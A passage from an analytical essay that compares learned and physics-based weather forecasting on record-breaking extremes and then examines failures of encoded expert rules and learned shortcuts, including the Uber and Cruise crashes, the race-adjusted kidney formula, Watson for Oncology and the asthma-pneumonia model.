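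However, averaging does not explain why HRES was more accurate. If a single physics run produced one of the two outcomes by chance, it would predict 38 °C on four-fifths of the days that reached 43 °C. Its mean squared error on those days would be 20, compared with 16 for the average. HRES also had its biggest advantage at short range, when the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should matter least. It must have had better information, had a useful tendency to predict extremes, or been scored in a way that favoured it.

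The choice of reference data clearly affected the results for temperature. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against the European centre's own estimate of the weather, called an *analysis*. This is standard practice because each model is judged against the data it starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured every model's errors against both ERA5 and the analysis. The table gives typical errors two days ahead for the same ERA5 records.

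| Records and yardstick | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, against the centre's analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against the centre's analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For both heat and cold, the more accurate forecasts came from whichever side started from the data used to score them. Zhang and colleagues had also scored every model against the centre's analysis, and HRES was the most accurate, but that comparison favours HRES. For wind, HRES was more accurate against either set of reference data, so its advantage on wind records is the more reliable part of the original finding.

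### Learned models that forecast a range

Newer learned models also produce ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data, and were still testing them in May 2026. Two other groups published tests in October.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the squared penalty from Recht's proof to score the probability each forecast gave to a record. Three days ahead, the penalty was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the physics ensemble.

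The physics ensemble's main fault was that its range was too narrow. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, the temperature was higher than any forecast in the physics ensembles issued 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned models gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the new record.

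The laws of physics still held in the heat, but a physics ensemble also relies on experts' approximations for conditions near the ground and their choices about how much to vary the starting points. Errors in either can make the ensemble's range of forecasts too narrow.

Wessel and colleagues corrected part of the fault with a standard statistical adjustment, which learns from earlier forecasts how far to shift and widen the ensemble in each grid cell. It reduced the share of records beyond every forecast in the ensemble to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the learned models. The adjusted ensemble then predicted records too often, and its penalty was only 14% below the original's. Still, this simple combination of physics and learning achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage.

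Here too, the result depended on which dataset was used to judge the forecasts. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the centre's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and both learned models beat the physics ensemble again. But about half of the station records were hotter than anything the learned models had forecast. A grid cell covers a wide area, so its forecast probably smooths out local peaks.

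Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year and examined heat further beyond the old records. In two-day forecasts, the learned models scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble at the record, and 55% to 62% better for heat more than two local standard deviations beyond it.

A soft ceiling should have had the opposite effect. But only 28 readings were that hot, many of them probably from the same heatwaves, and the physics ensemble had overestimated the probability of such heat by a factor of about eight. Most of the learned models' gain came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 readings, three of the four learned models did worse than the physics ensemble. A warning service that considers a missed heatwave much worse than a false alarm should give those readings more weight than the overall score does.

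The two groups even disagree about what is wrong with the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it gave records too little probability, but they used a different standard of comparison and a finer grid. If a physics model's usual temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's, its forecasts will break ERA5 records too often in some places and too rarely in others.

The results for cold were more convincing because all four learned models also beat the physics ensemble on the deepest cold records that actually occurred. The results for wind were mixed. Three models beat the ensemble at the record itself, but two of them no longer did so for the most extreme winds at longer range. The fourth, a deliberately small model, did worse than the ensemble throughout.

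### Storms in the right place but too weak

Hurricanes are another hard test because strong ones are a tiny part of any weather archive. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's model did best up to three days ahead in its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin, although evacuation decisions depend mostly on forecasts three to five days ahead. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting a cyclone's track, strength and wind structure. The company says its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

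In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) independently tested archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts. For about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, the model assigned a higher probability to the storm's true position than the European physics ensemble did. However, the paper cites another benchmark in which an American physics ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned models did.

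WeatherNext 2 underestimated the storms' strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. DeepMind reports better accuracy on storm strength, perhaps because it used a different comparison or a different version of the model. The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, and WeatherNext 2's storms were about as strong as ERA5's, even though the model's developers had trained it further on the centre's analysis. A physics-based model doesn't learn its winds from ERA5, so it can avoid that error. Built-in knowledge may therefore help when the data are wrong as well as when they are missing.

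Learned models can pick up physical relationships that nobody built in. For example, stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre. WeatherNext 2's training scored wind and pressure separately, so it didn't directly reward the model for keeping them consistent. The storms it forecast still followed the relationship almost as closely as those in the weather centre's analysis, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88 respectively. The relationship held even though such storms were rare in the training data, but this doesn't show that the model learned why it holds.

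### New in one place, familiar in another

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. Heat that was unprecedented in London is common in southern Spain. The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was also unprecedented there, yet GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have been because the weather pattern resembled past extremes in other regions.

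If this is right, learned models should do worst on events with no counterpart anywhere in their data. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment consistent with this, in which FourCastNet, an older learned model, became substantially better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. But Dubai is a single case, and the record tests left out rainfall. Kyle Hilburn, a research scientist at Colorado State University, told Tandon that extreme rain is hard both to model and to observe.

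Physics-based climate models can also supply missing examples by generating plausible heatwaves and storms that have never happened, which developers can add to the training data. Other developers build hybrids, in which learned components replace some of the approximations inside a physics-based model. Engelke told Tandon that a hybrid could be the "best of both worlds", but there is much less evidence on how hybrids handle record-breaking weather. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a project, supported by the World Meteorological Organization, that is collecting forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models in one database so that researchers can compare them. KIT reports that the researchers advise running physics-based and learned models side by side. The October results do not weaken that advice, though they do weaken the case for treating physics as the safer choice for heat.

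### A checklist for choosing simple models

Most high-stakes fields have no equivalent of the equations that describe the atmosphere. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, a preprint from the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that in medicine, finance and policy the patterns in the data change too quickly for large models, and that a simple model with inputs chosen by experts will hold up better because it can't learn the patterns that are about to disappear. Lukas offers a five-part checklist, the Regime Index, for deciding in advance whether a field has this problem.

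| Question | Scores 1 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do relationships last? | They weaken within two to five years | They hold for decades |
| Do models transfer between places? | Only after retraining | Yes, because data are standardised |
| Is there enough data? | Under 100 cases per variable that really matters | Over 1,000 |
| Are outcomes clear? | They are subjective or stand-ins for the real outcome | They are objective, such as a win or a loss |
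| Are causes known? | They are unknown or disputed | Known laws can go into the model |

The score can include half points. A total of 3 to 5 means choosing a simple model, 0 to 1 means choosing a complex one, and anything in between means testing both. A field whose relationships change does not count as stable, whatever its total.

Lukas applied the index to 15 fields and reports that it matched the kind of model that performed better in 13. Lukas calls this test exploratory and chose the fields to cover the whole range, so they are not a representative sample. Ten unstable fields, such as sepsis and stock returns, scored 3 or more, and five stable ones, such as board games and protein structure, scored 0 or 1. But none scored in between, so the index has been tested only on fields that are easy to tell apart.

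The 13 matches also depend on how Lukas picks a winner. In unstable fields, the winner is the model whose accuracy changes least, even if the other model is still more accurate. If the winner were instead the model with the higher accuracy on new data, the simple model would win in six of the ten unstable fields, tie in one and lose in three. The number of matches would then fall from 13 to 11 out of 15.

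Lukas ran two analyses that show why the difference matters. One predicts deaths among intensive-care patients, using 68,546 stays, and the other predicts which borrowers will default on a loan. In each, Lukas trained a simple regression and a neural network on the earliest period and tested them on two later ones. The table gives their AUROC.

| Model | Training period | Next period | Last period |
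|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Intensive care, neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Loans, regression | At least 0.674 | At least 0.674 | At least 0.694 |
| Loans, transformer | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.681 |

In intensive care, the network's score fell by 0.194 between the first period and the last, while the regression's hardly changed. The network still ranked patients slightly better in both later periods, by about 0.02, although Lukas counts the result as a win for the regression. The network's score of 0.954 in the first period came from data it had trained on, so part of the fall probably reflects memorised patients rather than a change in medicine. A hospital that relied on that score would badly overestimate how well the network ranks later patients.

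The models also had different inputs. The regression used nine that experts had chosen, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, while the network used every available number. The comparison can't show whether the regression was steady because of its simple form or because of the experts' choice of inputs.

The loan result supports Lukas better. The preprint gives only the regression's lowest score, 0.674, and its improvement of 0.020 between the first period and the last, so the regression scored at least 0.694 on the latest loans. The transformer scored 0.681, which makes the regression both steadier and more accurate. The score of a third model, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, fell by 0.020. Lukas describes that model's training score as similar to the transformer's, which would put gradient boosting at about 0.70 on the latest loans. The loan data are therefore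 evidence against the transformer, but not clearly against every flexible model.

Lukas also proposes a test that is more useful than the index. A developer fits a simple model and a complex one, compares them on later or different cases, and adopts the complex one only if it is better by a margin fixed in advance. The intensive-care network would pass with a margin of 0.01 and fail with one of 0.05. Unlike the winner's rule in the 15 fields, this test takes accuracy on new cases into account.

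### Stable laws, missing extremes

Lukas gives weather a score of 0, the most stable possible, and counts it as a field where scale is enough, citing evidence that GraphCast's forecasts beat those of physics-based models. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared the following month, GraphCast was one of the models that did worse than HRES on record-breaking events. Both results can be true because Lukas's evidence concerns overall performance. The index also has no question about whether the data contain the extremes.

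Stable laws don't guarantee that the data cover the conditions a model will face. If a certain heatwave has a 1% chance of striking a given place each year, the probability that a 39-year archive, covering 1979 to 2017, contains one there is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. About two places in three will have no example. Taking four readings a day gives plenty of data per variable but doesn't add any years. As the climate warms, future heat also moves further from what the archive contains, although the laws governing it stay the same.

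Distribution shift can take two forms, and knowledge helps with each in a different way. In a record heatwave, the cases are new but the physical laws still hold, so an equation can extend a forecast beyond the data. Lukas gives the medical example of a dosing model that follows how a drug moves through the body, which keeps its predictions physically possible at doses nobody has tried. In intensive care, the relationships themselves can change. US hospitals adopted a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015, and a model could not have predicted from any law of nature how they would use it. Even without predicting the new conditions, an expert can make the model less dependent on the old ones by leaving out inputs whose meaning is likely to change.

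Neither kind of help is certain. The weight formula depends on the expert's error on the new cases, and the physics ensemble's error on the heat of 2022 was large. Such errors are also a problem for another of Lukas's proposals, a simple "gatekeeper" model that runs beside the complex one and halts the system when their answers differ too much. In London, a gatekeeper based on the physics ensemble might have halted the learned forecasts that gave record heat a higher probability. If a disagreement sent both forecasts to a meteorologist instead, the warning could still go out.

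## Where encoded expert knowledge went wrong

Forecasters find out within days whether a heat forecast was wrong. Errors in other kinds of encoded expert knowledge have lasted for years or been discovered only after someone was hurt. The designers of a self-driving car left out a category of pedestrian, and another company's car followed a sensible rule in a situation it did not fit. A formula for kidney function adjusted for race, and software that recommended cancer treatments applied one hospital's preferences worldwide. Fewer built-in rules would have prevented only some of these errors.

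### A pedestrian the software had no place for

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in that time.

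The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. It based the prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that the designers had assigned to the object's class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

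| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
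| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it had no past positions to show that she was moving across the road. When her classification briefly stayed the same, the software used the goal assigned to vehicles or bicycles, which was to travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this. Its safety drivers had trained for it with motorised dummies on a closed course, and they told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

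Another set of rules delayed and limited the braking. The designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so after detecting an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. It also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let the braking force build up by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to make the collision less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

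Even within these limits, a car travelling at 44 mph can stop in roughly 40 metres, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first three and a half seconds after detection would have left enough time to stop.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well the system would have done. Volvo's brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before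 impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the benefit probably came from braking immediately and hard.

A system that learned motion directly from objects' positions, without classifying the objects, might well have predicted the crossing. Uber instead kept the classes but stopped discarding earlier positions, removed the one-second wait, let braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's system on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber did this test itself. Because the new software also included other changes, the test does not show how much each repair contributed.

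The explicit design made the diagnosis much easier, because investigators could see the class the system assigned and the path it predicted at each moment, and so identify the faulty steps. But the design had not helped anyone find those steps before the crash, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

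Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it. The car is trying to reach a stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, this is only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

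Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff had connected to it.

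Another built-in check, a rule for mechanical faults, ended the dragging. It stopped the car because the woman's body was holding back one of the wheels and the wheel speeds no longer matched. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. A system trained to imitate good drivers might have done the same, but recordings of drivers with a person under the car must be extremely rare. The learned part of Cruise's system had also done badly before the impact. A deep-learning model predicted that the woman would be out of the way in time, so the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rules on approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The predicted paths of the woman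 and the other car then indicated that they would collide, but the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have been barely soon enough. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman blames the slow response, while Exponent doubts that the collision was avoidable and thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

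The dragging was unjustified on either view, and a stricter rule would have prevented it. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should not move again without at least the approval of remote staff. Cruise made a narrower fix. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the crash, covers 950 vehicles and describes a software update that would have kept the taxi stationary.

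Cruise estimated that the fault would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%. Simulating a collision with a person lying in front of the car could have exposed the fault in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to test that situation.

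### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by estimating how fast they filter blood. The estimate, called eGFR, comes from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when the eGFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. More waiting time means higher priority for a kidney.

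For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dl, the equation that US researchers published in 2009 is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

and the result was then multiplied by 1.159 if he was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the 2021 replacement, which has slightly different constants and no race term. The table applies both to a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6.

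| Equation | eGFR | Earns waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not recorded as Black | 17.9 | Yes |
| 2009, patient recorded as Black | 20.8 | No |
| 2021, any patient | 19.1 | Yes |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's eGFR before the race adjustment had to fall to 17.3 for him to start earning waiting time for a kidney transplant. If it fell two points a year, he would start about 16 months later than a white man with identical blood tests.

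The adjustment had passed the usual statistical tests. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the developers combined ten studies that had measured filtration directly, fitted a regression that included race, and checked the equation on 16 other groups of patients. In the data, Black participants had faster filtration on average than others with the same creatinine. The equation applied that average difference to every Black patient, although nobody had established its cause or whether that cause applied to the patient being treated.

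The estimate was still biased after the adjustment was removed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one group that found modest bias in a version without race and another that found larger bias and lower accuracy. Both groups saw promise in cystatin C, another substance in the blood, because equations based on it were equally accurate whatever the patient's race. A better measurement is therefore a better remedy than either including race in the creatinine equation or removing it.

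A less constrained system would probably have made the same error. The 1.159 adjustment came from data, and a flexible network trained on the same patients could have learned the same difference. It might have done so even without race as an input, if other inputs revealed it. Because the equation's adjustment was a single published number, critics could calculate its effect on any patient, and laboratories could remove it.

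Correcting the equation still took years. In July 2020, American kidney specialists set up a task force, which recommended the 2021 equation. In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, barred hospitals from using race-based estimates. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that, from January 2023, hospitals had to find the Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed and give them the waiting time they should have had.

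By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, which reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median gain was 1.7 years, a large correction compared with the average kidney wait of three to five years reported in Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026). Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may account for part of the increase.

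Hospitals could correct past estimates of kidney function by recalculating them from old blood results, if those results still existed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Only 109 received credit for extra waiting time. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died.

### One hospital's preferences

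IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system sorted treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. It also displayed supporting literature, but its recommendations came from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors. The journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in STAT in 2018 that much of this training used invented patients. The system had therefore learned which treatments a small group of specialists would choose, rather than which had helped patients live longer.

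Hospitals elsewhere compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' decisions. In 73% of 638 breast cancer cases in Bengaluru, India, specialists had chosen a treatment that Watson recommended or suggested considering (Somashekhar et al., 2018). Agreement rose to 93% when the specialists reviewed the disputed cases, partly because treatments had changed since their original decisions. In China, Zhou et al. (2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, which Chinese hospitals see far more often than American ones and treat differently. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations.

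These percentages measure how closely Watson matched local practice, not whether its advice was good. Doctors in Bengaluru and New York could share the same mistake, and an American treatment might have been better for some of the Chinese patients. Judging the advice would have required comparing patient outcomes, which agreement studies do not do.

Of the four failures, this one is the best argument for less constraint. A general model trained on guidelines from many countries, and told which drugs a Chinese hospital has, would probably suit that hospital better than a system trained on one New York hospital's choices. But a model trained on a single hospital's records would be just as narrow, even if no expert had written a rule.

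Watson was also hard to correct locally. The doctors' preferences were embedded in its training, so a hospital in China could not simply delete the American ones the way laboratories deleted the race adjustment. A few explicit limits would have helped. For example, a check of drug warnings would have blocked a suggestion that Ross and Swetlitz described from a test case, in which Watson suggested a drug for a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding although the drug carried a warning about that danger. Sloan Kettering said that the case was part of testing and that no real patient was involved.

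### Advice that goes out of date

Expert knowledge that was right when someone encoded it can also become wrong within a few years. In *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, Martínez García and colleagues (2014) followed 113 recommendations from Spanish national guidelines and looked for new evidence that would change them. Using survival analysis, they estimated that 92% of the recommendations were still valid after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four.

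If one recommendation in five goes out of date over three years, a program that encodes a guideline will probably contain outdated advice by then, because it usually contains many recommendations. If it has 20 and each goes out of date independently, the chance that all are still valid is 19% after one year and under 2% after three. These figures are too pessimistic because recommendations on the same disease often change together. Still, an American study by Shekelle and colleagues (2001), which judged whole guidelines, estimated that half were out of date after 5.8 years.

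Both studies cover only a few guidelines from particular programmes, and a drug's maximum dose may stay valid much longer than advice on which new cancer drug to try first. A general model may have been trained on the new evidence sooner, but it might still repeat the old advice, because its training text usually contains many more years of the old version than of the new one. A hospital can at least check which version of an encoded rule is in force and replace it on a particular day.

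### What "validated" has to mean

People call a rule "validated" when it has passed almost any kind of test. Before a rule constrains a general model in a high-stakes decision, it should have passed a test on outcomes in the setting where the model will use it, and it should have a review date.

Tests of an encoded rule have to measure the outcome that the decision is meant to improve. Researchers had compared the kidney equation with measured filtration, which was a reasonable test of an estimate. Once the waiting list relied on that estimate, somebody also needed to check who was getting transplants and when. A test of a limit on discharging chest-pain patients has to track what happens to them over the following weeks, including events that other hospitals treat.

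Testing a rule where it will be used doesn't always require repeating a large trial. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients with low HEART scores have less than a 2% risk of a major cardiac event. If it follows 150 of them and none has an event, it can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 2%. If one has an event, it needs about 240 patients for the same confidence. A busy emergency department could collect that many within months, and should do so again after changing its troponin test. With cars, dangerous situations are too rare to wait for, so developers have to create them in simulation or on a test track, including the state of the car and its surroundings after something has already gone wrong.

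A review date is necessary because, as Recht points out, a statistical rule rests on the assumption that the future will be like the past. The Spanish figures suggest reviewing medical recommendations at least every three years. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as a new laboratory test, a new drug, a different group of patients or a run of overrides that turn out to be right.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens if the review date passes without a review. Letting the rule lapse could allow the model to send high-risk patients home, but if the rule stayed in force unchanged, the date would have no effect. A safer default is to keep the rule in force, send each case it blocks to a doctor, and name the person who must either renew or withdraw the rule.

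## Where learned systems picked up the wrong pattern

Staff can read an encoded rule and set a date to review it, but a learned model may depend on a pattern that nobody wrote down. Developers usually test a model by training it on most of their records and checking it on the rest, which often fails to reveal the pattern. If the records contain a misleading pattern, both parts contain it, so a model that relies on it does well in the test and fails wherever the pattern no longer holds. Researchers call such a pattern a *shortcut*.

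### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that the team still decided not to use the networks on patients.

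The warning came from a less accurate model in the same project, one that learned readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

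Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana says an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should use the pattern. The hospitals wanted to know who would be safe at home, but their records had little evidence about this for patients with asthma, because doctors had rarely sent them home. Sending them home based on the model's predictions would have taken away the treatment that made them low-risk.

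The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared safe. So the team chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could read and change by hand.

### How experts can edit a model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a type of model that is both readable and accurate. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and described each patient with 46 inputs. The model has the form

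log odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk of death. Each x is an input, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. Because the model only adds the terms, doctors can see from a graph of each curve how much that input raises or lowers the risk.

On 4,352 test patients, this model reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model gave up little or no accuracy. For the original project, doctors had divided inputs such as age into ranges they considered meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues made the new model use those ranges instead of learning its own curves, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

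The graph for asthma showed the old error: the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can correct this by setting the term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's other inputs give a risk of 10%, and the learned asthma term of −0.5 lowers it to 6.3%. Setting the term to zero restores the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15.5%.

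The records include too few untreated patients with asthma to show which correction is right, so the size of the term has to come from doctors or other studies. The edited model will probably also score slightly worse on the test patients, because those with asthma received intensive care too. A hospital that judged the edit by the test score would therefore undo it.

The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating these terms before editing them.

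### Why deleting asthma would not have been enough

The 2015 paper lists deleting the asthma input as one possible fix for a neural network, but Caruana later argued that deleting such inputs does not solve the problem. Without the input, the model would predict the same risk for a patient with asthma as for a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low for someone who may go home untreated.

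If asthma were removed from the model's inputs, other inputs could take over part of its effect. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are both more common in people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining the model changes the graphs of related inputs. Wheezing might then appear to lower the risk, even in patients without asthma, and experts would no longer have an asthma graph to correct. Caruana recommends keeping the input during training and editing its term afterwards.

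Fixing the direction of an effect before training can have the same problem. If developers prevent the asthma term from lowering the predicted risk, the model will fit the records best by setting the term to zero, which is equivalent to removing asthma from the model. Such a constraint works better where data are scarce than where they are misleading. In the pneumonia model, risk appeared to fall after age 100, an age that few patients had reached. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) shows a repair that stops the risk from falling with age.

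### X-rays that reveal the hospital

X-ray images have no labelled input, such as "asthma", that a person can inspect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from Indiana. The study used 158,323 images in total. One of the researchers, Eric Oermann, later led the NYU comparison of general models with clinical tools.

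About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image would reach an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. The network trained on both reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its scores within each of the two hospitals were also much lower, at 0.805 and 0.733, because identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients within it.

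Another network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

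To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
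| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that scored lowest on the ordinary test scored highest on the Indiana images. The models for all four uneven groups did worse there than the model for the even one, though these figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

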